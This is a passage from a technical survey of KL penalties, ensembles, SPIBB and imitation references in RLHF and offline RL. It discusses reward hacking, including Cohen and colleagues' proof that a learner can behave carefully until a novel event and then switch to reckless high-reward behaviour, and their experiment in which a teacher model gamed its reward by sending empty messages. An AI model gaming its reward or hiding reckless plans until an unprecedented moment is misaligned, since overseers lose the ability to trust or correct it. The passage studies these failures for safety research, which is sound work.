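|---|---|---|---|
| χPO, with β tuned to the data | True reward | The policy it is compared with | 4 times |
| KL-PCB, strong penalty | KL-regularized reward | Best regularized policy | 2 times |
| KL-PCB, weak penalty | KL-regularized reward | Best regularized policy | 4 times |
| KL-PCB with the forward divergence, strong penalty | Forward-KL-regularized reward | Best regularized policy | 2 times |
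| χ² penalty, plain estimates | χ²-regularized reward | None | 2 times |

### Ensembles in place of counts

KL-PCB requires a count or a valid margin for every response, and neither exists for language models. The most common substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. If their scores for a response differ widely, those scores are probably unreliable.

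Developers combine the scores in several ways. They may take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of these from one formula:

r̃ = −β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

The average is over the ensemble's possible scores. r̃ approaches the ordinary average when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. Keeping only the first two terms of an expansion of r̃ gives the average score minus variance/(2β).

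Suppose five reward models score one response 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and all five give a second response 0.5. The first response wins on average score, with 0.60. The formula lowers its score to 0.51 at β = 0.5 and 0.33 at β = 0.1, so the second response wins at the smaller β. At β = 0.1, the variance shortcut gives the first response 0.10, which is below all five models' scores, so the shortcut can penalize disagreement more than using the lowest score would.

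In this formula, β is also the weight of the KL penalty. Lowering it lets the learner move further from the reference but also makes it more cautious about disputed responses. With an ordinary KL penalty, lowering β has only the first effect.

Reward models in an ensemble can all make the same mistake when they are trained on the same thin data. If five models all learn from C's single win, all five may rate C highly, and their agreement looks like confidence. Training each model on a random resample of the data helps somewhat, because about 37% of the resamples would leave out C's win, but no resample can contain a loss for C. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier paper whose title gives the usual conclusion, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

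The other drawback is that running several reward models takes more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as one shared network with several small output layers, or one network with several sets of small add-on weights (LoRA). In a comparison it cites, the LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better. This fits the concern about shared mistakes, since models that share everything except an output layer are less likely to disagree. Another design averages the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model but leaves no disagreement to measure.

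### Other penalties for uncertainty

A developer can also apply pessimism when choosing among finished responses, without retraining the language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) modifies best-of-n sampling by subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each candidate's score before picking the highest-scoring one.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar rule with a guarantee. It computes a confidence interval for the reward model's parameters, uses it to derive an interval for each candidate's score, and ranks the candidates by the lower ends of those score intervals. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the parameter interval is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as the dataset grows, so its stated confidence is least dependable when data are scarce.

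*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* penalizes unusual representations. It justifies this penalty by showing that, if the true score is a linear function of the representation h, the error in a score is at most a constant times √( hᵀΣ⁻¹h ), where Σ summarizes the starting model's representations. The proof again uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to features instead of density ratios. The bound relies on the assumptions that the true score is linear in h and that the reward model is accurate on what the starting model writes.

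Some uncertainty has nothing to do with thin data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of models disagrees and also when human judges do. More comparisons would eventually settle the disagreement between models, but if people want different things, more data will only measure their disagreement more precisely. A learner that discounts rewards the same way in both cases may avoid a well-studied response because people disagree about it.

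### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler approach leaves the rewards alone and adds a second term to DPO's objective. The term rewards the new model for keeping a high probability on responses that the reference writes:

a weight · E_ref[ β · log π(a|s) ] + the usual DPO objective

Developers like this because it resembles the supervised fine-tuning they already do. It also counters DPO's tendency to make the responses in the data less likely.

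The theoretical case for it starts from the pessimistic problem of choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Solving this directly is hard for a language model. Earlier researchers reversed the order, first finding the least favourable reward function and then the best policy for it, which reduces the problem to the simple objective above. Huang and colleagues point out that the two orders are sure to give the same answer only if the set of reward functions is *convex*, meaning that it contains every blend of any two members. The set of reward functions that a neural network can represent generally isn't convex.

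The proof that it matters reuses the DPO counterexample, in which two candidate reward functions, one favouring Good and the other Bad, can fit the data equally well. The supervised term can't distinguish between them because the two resulting policies are mirror images and give the same average log-probability to the reference's responses. The learner may therefore choose the wrong policy, however heavily it weights the term.

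If blends of the two original functions were allowed, the least favourable function would give both responses 0.5, and at β = 0.05 the policy would play Safe 98% of the time. Without blends, the policy can play Bad 99.5% of the time. For larger values of β, the loss in an extended version of the example may shrink only in proportion to 1/log n, so halving it can require squaring n, the size of the dataset. χPO's loss on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

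Like the original counterexample, this assumes that the learner breaks ties in the worst way. It rules out a general guarantee but leaves open whether the extra term helps on ordinary data. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) gives some evidence for DPO with three corrections combined, for faulty labels, overoptimization and excessive length. In a test with β = 0.05, the version with all three had the highest length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model among the variants compared. That test collected new labels in each of three rounds, so it is weak evidence about a learner with a fixed dataset.

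*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) focuses on the training data, rather than the objective, as the source of over-optimization. Methods that train on a fixed set of responses degrade more than those that sample from the current policy. The paper's hypothesis is that part of a DPO-style loss acts as a KL penalty only if the responses come from the current policy. On old responses, the same term can push the model further from the reference, increasingly so as the model moves away. The proposed remedy weights each old response by how likely the current policy is to write it. These weights are density ratios over whole responses, so they vary most for the policies that have moved furthest, which most need the correction.

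## What if the reference is itself a guess where data is sparse?

The methods so far treat the baseline's probabilities as known. That is reasonable when the baseline is a program that the learner can run in any state, or an expert available to answer questions. Often the designer has only records of what people did, such as a hospital's records of its doctors' decisions or, for a language model, text that people wrote. The reference is then a second model, trained to imitate the people the designer trusts. Where records are sparse, its probabilities are partly guesses, and that is where the learner relies on them most.

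*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses a simple imitator that mixes the recorded action frequencies with a prior guess. In a state with N records and |A| possible actions, the guess has a weight of |A|/(N + |A|). With four actions, that weight is 4% with 100 records, 50% with four records and 100% with none.

In the running example, the baseline never plays D, so always playing D has an infinite KL divergence from it. If the learner instead uses this imitator as its reference, with a uniform prior guess, the divergence is only log 104, or 4.6, after the 100 recorded draws. It falls to 2.1 in a state with only four records, none of them of D, and to 1.4 in a state with no records. The penalty for doing something the trusted policy never does is therefore weakest where there is least data. D is a good action in this example, but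 other actions that a baseline avoids may be bad ones.

Better training can't remove this guesswork. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers prompts with two correct answers, where the demonstrator may favour either one. On a prompt outside the training data, the imitator can't tell which. If it gives any probability to an answer that the demonstrator never gives, its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. The paper proves that for any number of demonstrations, there is some distribution of prompts on which no imitator can avoid infinite divergence in the worst case.

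### Close to the copy, far from the original

If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart. KL divergence doesn't obey this rule, which mathematicians call the triangle inequality. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove it with a biased coin. The trusted policy τ never shows heads. The imitation β shows heads with probability ε/2, for some small ε, and the new policy π copies β exactly. Then

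D_KL(τ ‖ β) = −log(1 − ε/2) < ε

D_KL(π ‖ β) = 0

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = ∞

With ε = 0.01, the imitation shows heads once in 200 tosses and its error is only 0.005. The new policy is at zero distance from the imitation, yet it does something the trusted policy never does.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. Imitation training usually minimizes D_KL(τ ‖ β), which averages over the actions of the trusted policy τ. This penalizes the imitator β heavily for missing something τ does, but very little for giving a small probability to something τ never does. The KL penalty on the learner π uses D_KL(π ‖ β), so the learner can build its policy from actions that τ never takes but β gives a small probability.

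### What an ideal imitator cannot exclude

A good imitator might keep such probabilities too small to matter. Cohen and colleagues examine the best imitator that theory offers, *Solomonoff induction*, which no computer can run exactly. It gives every computer program that could have produced the data a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It therefore favours simple explanations without excluding complicated ones.

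Suppose a trusted operator has always acted carefully, and a red lamp on the control panel has never lit. The imitator considers two rules, "always careful" and "careful until the lamp lights, then reckless forever", and the second starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. The two rules make identical predictions until the lamp lights, so after a million careful actions the odds are still 1 to 1,000. When the lamp does light, the imitator gives permanent recklessness a probability of 1/1,001. A learner that turns reckless at that moment has a total divergence from the imitator of log 1,001, or 6.9, all of it from the first reckless action. After that action, the imitator is certain of the second rule and predicts more recklessness, so further reckless actions add nothing to the divergence.

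The theorem generalizes this case. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x, U for the utility function that the learner maximizes, ξ for the ideal imitator, and h for the history so far. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target value v below the best achievable value of U, some policy π achieves more than v and satisfies

D_KL(π ‖ ξ) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) ] / log 2

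where d is a small constant. The divergence is the total over all the learner's remaining actions, however many there are.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues pair every program in the mixture with a longer twin. The twin behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. If the extra code takes Δ bits (the sum in the brackets), each twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. The two make the same predictions until E, so the data can't change that ratio. Together the twins hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-value policy gives it. This limits the divergence to Δ · log 2, a little under half the published bound. If the extra code took 100 bits, the limit would be 69, or 0.00007 per action over a million actions.

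A learner with a fixed divergence budget can copy the imitator without using any of the budget until something new happens, then use all of it at once.

### What the theorem assumes

The bound is useful only if the event and the utility function are simple to describe. A sum of rewards is simple, and events such as "the lamp lights" may be too. The last term is harder to judge. Since v can be any number below the maximum, one can choose a v that makes v·ξ(h) a simple number, though this may reduce the value.

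The theorem shows that high-value policies exist near the imitator, but not that they are harmful or that training would find them. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that the utility function is imperfect and that near-maximal scores on it are therefore likely to be bad. They trust the reference's human models only to avoid the bad outcomes at issue. A policy's value is also an estimate, because ξ predicts the environment's responses as well as the operator's actions.

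It would not help to replace the KL divergence with *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that a learner with a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for U, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

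### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of trusted actions in the training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps mainly because more of the simple events have already happened. Those events are no longer unprecedented, so K(E) has to grow. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life.

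They prove that, as time t passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log t and log log t. The proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which is always new when it happens and takes about K(T) bits to describe. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. After a million steps, for example, step 10¹⁰⁰ is still to come, and it takes only a few symbols to write down.

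Such a step may come long after any real system has stopped running, so we can learn little from the proof alone about how often simple new events occur in practice. Cohen and colleagues offer the analogy of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference. Another model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

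The usual per-token penalty was hard to tune. A weak penalty no longer constrained the teacher once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a policy network with a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of those four because it had learned much less than the others.

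With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These usually got empty replies, which the rating model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. Once the transcript showed a pattern of them, the reference predicted more, so continuing used little of the budget. This teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With a budget of 10, the teacher moved towards empty messages with moderate success.

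GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the reference's teaching better than the budget-10 teacher's 85% of the time and the budget-20 teacher's 89% of the time. It also rated the reference's transcripts more complex or unpredictable in 71% and 96% of the comparisons, respectively. Doubling the conversation length without raising the budget lowered the average divergence per token, but empty messages stayed about as frequent at a budget of 10 and became more frequent at 20. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

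The experiment doesn't directly measure how far the silent teacher is from real ones. If a behaviour occurs in a share q of human conversations, a policy that always shows it has a divergence of log(1/q) from people, which exceeds 10 once q is below 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one training conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to whether it is optimal, so the experiment doesn't test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Giving half marks to an empty reply is a separate flaw in the reward, and no reference that matched human teachers exactly was available for comparison.

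The paper describes all leading language models as KL-regularized, but many recent training recipes have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far the policy can move from the reference but does not correct the reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

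Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, which comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator also keeps a weighted list of models of the trusted person, or demonstrator. But instead of averaging their predictions, it takes the lowest:

1. Rank the models by their current weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
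2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models remain. One gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0, and the other gives them 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, 0.80, 0.05 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 15% of the time. In the lamp example with α = 0.0001, both rules remain when the lamp lights. They have no action in common, so the imitator is certain to ask. If the operator then acts carefully, that one answer eliminates the reckless rule. With α = 0.01, the imitator would already have dropped the reckless rule and would carry on carefully without asking.

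If the true model of the demonstrator is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Every density ratio measured against the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio measured against the demonstrator, so

D_KL(π ‖ imitator) ≥ D_KL(π ‖ demonstrator)

Any limit on the first divergence therefore also limits the second, though the coin example showed that this isn't true for ordinary imitators. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

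The learner that uses this reference must also be able to decline to act, since there may be no complete policy close to probabilities that add up to less than one. How often it needs help depends on how quickly the models come to agree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over an infinite lifetime, is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

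where w is the true model's starting weight. The sum is finite, so requests must become rarer.

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary travel agency, where an employee chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients. A client quits on seeing strong evidence that the choices reflect someone else's tastes. There are 531,441 possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three in eight steps required a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those. With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to rule out anything in a run of this length.

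The guarantee also requires that one of the models match the demonstrator exactly, which is rarely realistic for a person. Setting α requires an estimate of w, and the paper gives no general method for estimating it. Nobody yet has a practical version for language models. An ensemble of models might approximate the list, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

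Later work extends the idea of asking for help from imitation to earning reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an algorithm for environments where some mistakes are permanent. Its average loss and average number of requests per step both tend to zero over time. It relies on similar states calling for similar behaviour. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers a learner with nobody to ask. At each step, the learner can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to find out where acting is better than abstaining, and its average loss can't be driven to zero.

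### References that are too sure of themselves

An ideal Bayesian imitator spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar situations, but a neural network can do the opposite. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied robots whose reference policy is a bell curve over possible movements. A neural network learned the curve's mean and variance for each state from expert demonstrations. The variance should grow away from the demonstrations, where the network has less data. Instead it shrank to nearly zero, so the reference put almost all its probability near a single movement in states that were missing from the demonstrations.

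For two bell curves, the KL divergence includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ and μ₀ are the mean actions of the new policy and the reference, and σ₀² is the reference's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 125 at 0.001. The pull on the policy during training also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². A confident but wrong reference can therefore drown out the reward.

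To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean actions at a level that earned 60% of the best possible return, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the KL term and the training updates grew very large, and returns grew more slowly or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

Their remedy is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they compared references with the same mean actions but different variances. The mean actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the Gaussian process, success reached nearly 100%. The networks' variances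 already had a floor of about 0.01, so preventing extreme values was not enough. The Gaussian process took more computation. On a running robot, each round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 seconds instead of 12 with 15,000.

This remedy works because a wide reference leaves the robots free to try actions in unfamiliar states and see the results. A learner with a fixed dataset can't test its actions, so a wide reference would remove the penalty just where reward estimates are least reliable.

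### SPIBB with an estimated baseline

A baseline estimated from counts can make both mistakes. The estimated probability of an action is N(s,a)/N(s), the share of visits to a state in which the baseline took that action. An action missing from a state's few records therefore gets a probability of zero, however often the true baseline would take it. If a state has no records, the estimate gives every action equal probability, and SPIBB copies the whole estimate, so it acts at random there.

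*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* proves that part of SPIBB's guarantee survives. The proof treats the estimate as a policy that could have generated the data, applies the original theorem to it, and then limits how far its value can differ from the true baseline's. The tolerated loss rises from ζ to

ζ + [2R_max / (1 − γ)] · √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where R_max is the largest absolute reward, n is the number of recorded trajectories, and the accepted probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. No choice of N∧ reduces the added term. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping it below 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. The term depends on trajectories instead of steps because the steps within one trajectory are not independent evidence.

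The experiments went much better than this suggests. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. The researchers suggest that random errors in the estimate can help, because the learner benefits when an error favours a good action and can often avoid the states where an error favours a bad one. Safety suffered on small datasets, where SPIBB's worst runs with the estimate fell to about the level of the estimated baseline's own worst runs. With around 100 trajectories, they matched SPIBB's worst runs with the true baseline.

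In the helicopter task, which has continuous states, the researchers estimated the baseline either with a neural network or with distance-based pseudo-counts. They generated 1,000 datasets of each size. The true baseline scored 2.27:

| Method | Baseline | Average, 3,000 steps | Beat the true baseline | Average, 10,000 steps | Beat the true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | True | 2.85 | 93% | 3.34 | 99% |
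| SPIBB | Network | 2.29 | 58% | 2.97 | 97% |
| SPIBB | Pseudo-counts | 2.23 | 51% | 2.75 | 93% |
| Soft-SPIBB | True | 2.99 | 99% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Network | 2.48 | 76% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Pseudo-counts | 2.66 | 79% | 3.45 | 98% |
| Ordinary deep Q-network | None | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 8% |

With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with an estimated baseline beat the true baseline only slightly more than half the time, though it avoided the ordinary learner's disastrous results. The estimated baselines were themselves poor policies. With 10,000 steps, the pseudo-count estimate scored only 1.26, but Soft-SPIBB reached 3.45 from it, probably because its error budget lets it correct some of the estimate's mistakes.

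### How well do language models judge unfamiliar prompts?

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), there is strong evidence that models trained only to predict text are typically calibrated about the next token. This is weaker evidence that they are calibrated about the meaning of long answers, since many wordings can share a meaning.

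The usual reference, however, is a model that developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration got significantly worse after this step in a range of open models. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to tokens other than the recorded one, reduced the problem in some settings but helped much less in others. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) examines the problem across languages, including Yoruba. It suggests that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which hurts calibration on material unlike the tuning data.

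The evidence is mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared calibration after the first and last rounds of fine-tuning for 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 110, just over half, and only two of those changes were statistically significant.

A model's probabilities may also reflect unfamiliarity that its text doesn't express. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models in three languages and found that they predicted text on unfamiliar topics less well, but did not use phrases such as "not sure" significantly more often. This is less of a problem for a KL penalty than for a reader, because the penalty uses the probabilities and ignores any expressions of uncertainty in the text.

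Predicting what particular people will do is a closer test of imitation. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested how well models predict users' likes in Luxembourgish data. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 54% of the time, while a simple rule based on each user's past behaviour was right 59% of the time. The model gave its wrong answers an average probability of 72%. That resembles the robots' overconfident references, although one unusual task can't show how common the problem is. Scores like these also don't measure the accuracy of very small probabilities, like those the silent teacher exploited. Checking whether a behaviour with a predicted probability of 1 in 22,000 occurs that often would take far more than 22,000 examples.

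## When do the baseline's bad habits survive training?

A learner that falls back on a baseline keeps some of the baseline's mistakes. Under SPIBB, a mistake survives where there is too little data to reveal it, so more data eventually removes it, but a KL penalty can preserve a mistake however much data there is. Suppose the baseline in the four-action example generates so many draws that the estimates for A, B and C are exact. SPIBB then plays B every time. The KL-penalized learner with β = 0.1 still plays A 57.5% of the time, because the reference plays A ten times as often as B.

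### Harmful actions that SPIBB copies

Πb-SPIBB, the strict version, copies the baseline's probability for a rare action even if the action's few results were terrible. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with four actions, two of which have counts below the threshold:

| Action | Estimated value | Count | Baseline | Πb-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Low | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
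| 2 | 2 | High | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | High | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | Low | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The strict version drops action 2, which the baseline took most often, but keeps action 1, which looks even worse. Π≤b-SPIBB may lower a rare action's probability but not raise it, so it moves action 1's probability to action 3. This raises the policy's estimated value from 3.0 to 3.2.

If the baseline takes an action with probability p, the action's state needs about N∧/p visits before the strict version may change that probability. For C, which the baseline takes 1% of the time, that is about 500 visits with N∧ = 5 and 2,000 with N∧ = 20. Until then, the learner loses only 0.01 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.006 per play by copying C. The loss is much larger when the harm is severe and the risk recurs. Suppose each run passes through 100 states, and in each one the baseline has a 1% chance of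 taking an action that causes a crash. About 63% of runs then crash. SPIBB reproduces that rate as long as those actions stay below the threshold, and doing so doesn't violate its safety theorem.

The looser version removes a bad rare action only if the same state has a well-counted action with a higher estimate, so C survives in the running example. In a state with no well-counted actions, no probability may rise, and because the probabilities must add up to one, none can fall either. So with N∧ = 5, both versions copy the baseline exactly in a state with only four recorded visits, including a mistake that the baseline makes there nine times in ten.

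Π≤b-SPIBB still converges to a final policy, but the safety theorem no longer applies, because its proof relies on copying the baseline exactly. If the new policy drops a rare action, the recorded results of the steps leading up to it no longer show what the policy will do. Scholl and colleagues therefore call this version a "heuristic relaxation".

### What a poor baseline costs

Copying the baseline hurts performance more when the baseline makes more mistakes. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with 50 states (25, according to the paper's appendix) and 4 actions. The only reward was 1 for reaching a goal, which they placed in the hardest state to reach. They varied the baseline's quality from 0.1 to 0.9, where 0 is a uniformly random policy and 1 is the best possible policy.

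Each baseline started as the optimal policy, which was softened until its value fell halfway to a target. Its value was then lowered the rest of the way by repeatedly picking a random state and moving 0.1 of the probability from the best action to another one. The experiment had 100,000 runs, with datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

At quality 0.1, the ordinary learner beat SPIBB both on average and in its worst runs, though SPIBB caught up on larger datasets. With 50 states and 4 actions, there are 200 state-action pairs, and they need at least 2,000 recorded steps to all reach the threshold of 10 used in this test. Until then, SPIBB copies a nearly random policy in much of the problem, which helps explain the delay.

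At a baseline quality of 0.9, Π≤b-SPIBB had the best average score, and the ordinary learner was not far behind. In the worst 1% of runs, however, only the two SPIBB versions were safe, and even the method that subtracts a penalty from the rewards of rarely tried actions failed. Failures in this test can be small in absolute terms, because the score is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the optimum. At this quality, a score of −0.5 means losing only a twentieth of the distance between random and optimal play. Across all nine quality levels, Π≤b-SPIBB was safe in its worst runs, while the penalty method was unsafe with good baselines or small datasets.

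These baselines make random mistakes, whereas a real system may make the same mistake everywhere. Nadjahi and colleagues came closer to that case by adding a second, easier goal that the baseline was not built to reach. At quality 0.9, the ordinary learner and the penalty method now had the best averages, though they were still unsafe. This may be because copying the baseline hurts performance more when the baseline has a consistent bad habit. Soft-SPIBB, which can make small changes to rare actions, beat SPIBB on both average score and safety.

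### The reference-odds rule

For the KL penalty, the closed form of the best policy shows exactly how much of a habit survives. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels the normalizing constant Z:

π*(a₁)/π*(a₂) = [ π_ref(a₁)/π_ref(a₂) ] · exp( (r̂(a₁) − r̂(a₂))/β )

The new odds of one response over another are the reference's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. The same is true of two groups of responses, such as formal and chatty answers, if all responses within each group have the same reward.

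Suppose the reference favours a bad habit 100 to 1 over a better alternative. Training makes the alternative more likely than the habit only if its reward is higher by more than β · log 100, or 4.6β. Under the usual model of human preference, each gap corresponds to a share of people who prefer the alternative:

| β | Reward gap needed | Share of people preferring the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% |
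| 0.5 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 56% |

The habit can survive even when nine in ten people dislike it if the penalty for departing from the baseline is strong, but a modest majority is enough to remove it when the penalty is weak.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in a small simulation. One group of responses had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1, but the reference made the better group only about 15% as likely as the other. The rule predicts the policy will switch to the better group when β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

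When data are thin, lowering β to break a habit also gives more weight to unreliable estimates. In the running example, B's estimate is 0.18 higher than A's and the reference favours A 10 to 1, so B overtakes A only when β falls below about 0.077. By then the learner plays C half the time because of C's one lucky draw.

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so their relative odds are the same as under the reference for any β. This is common in mathematics training, where every correct answer typically gets a reward of 1. If a model starts out using one valid method 50 times as often as another, the training objective doesn't favor changing that ratio. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't help, because equal rewards also leave the reference's odds unchanged in the best policy that Zhao and colleagues derive for that case.

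DPO carries the habit over too, because its loss measures the new model's preference relative to the reference's, as *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains. Suppose the reference writes the rejected response 100 times as often as the preferred one, and 73% of people prefer the preferred one. At β = 0.5, DPO fits that preference perfectly by multiplying the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 7.4. The model then still writes the rejected response about 13 times as often.

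*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that training with a separate reward model can also favour the rejected response. It argues that with a reward model, this outcome correctly solves the stated objective, and developers can address it by adjusting β or improving the reward model.

### When people disagree

Many prompts have no single best answer, and a designer may want the model's answers to reflect how people's opinions are split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a KL penalty distorts this split in the model's answers even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

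One of their prompts asks for a drink suggestion. As an invented example, suppose people prefer tea to coffee 60 to 40, while the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model still suggests coffee 86% of the time because the reference's habit outweighs the preference. At β = 0.1, it suggests coffee only 13.5% of the time, which overstates the preference for tea. A β of about 0.156 would match the 60 to 40 preference, but a prompt with different reference odds would need a different β. If people were evenly divided, the model would suggest coffee 90% of the time at any β.

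Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. If the reference almost always chooses one of two responses, the trained model may do the same and practically ignore a minority view. They show that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

To see how often references are this lopsided, they generated pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference very often gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They acknowledge that much of this imbalance may come from length. A response's probability shrinks with every added token, so a long answer can be far less likely than a short one that expresses the same opinion.

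One remedy replaces the reference policy with a bonus for variety. The learner maximizes the average of r̂(a) − log π(a), and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂(a)), which matches the preferences in the reward model. This bonus is provably the only form of regularizer that produces this match, apart from added terms that don't affect the solution.

Without a reference, however, training did not keep the model's output readable. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones and that the reward model may score the meaningless ones unreliably.

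Their final version therefore brings the reference back in a limited role, using the variety bonus where the reference's probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's as a KL divergence. At β = 1, this divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, or about 29%, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B. At β = 0.1, it fell by only 13% for Llama-2-7B. The Llama model's responses also became much longer at β = 1, averaging 254 tokens instead of 108.

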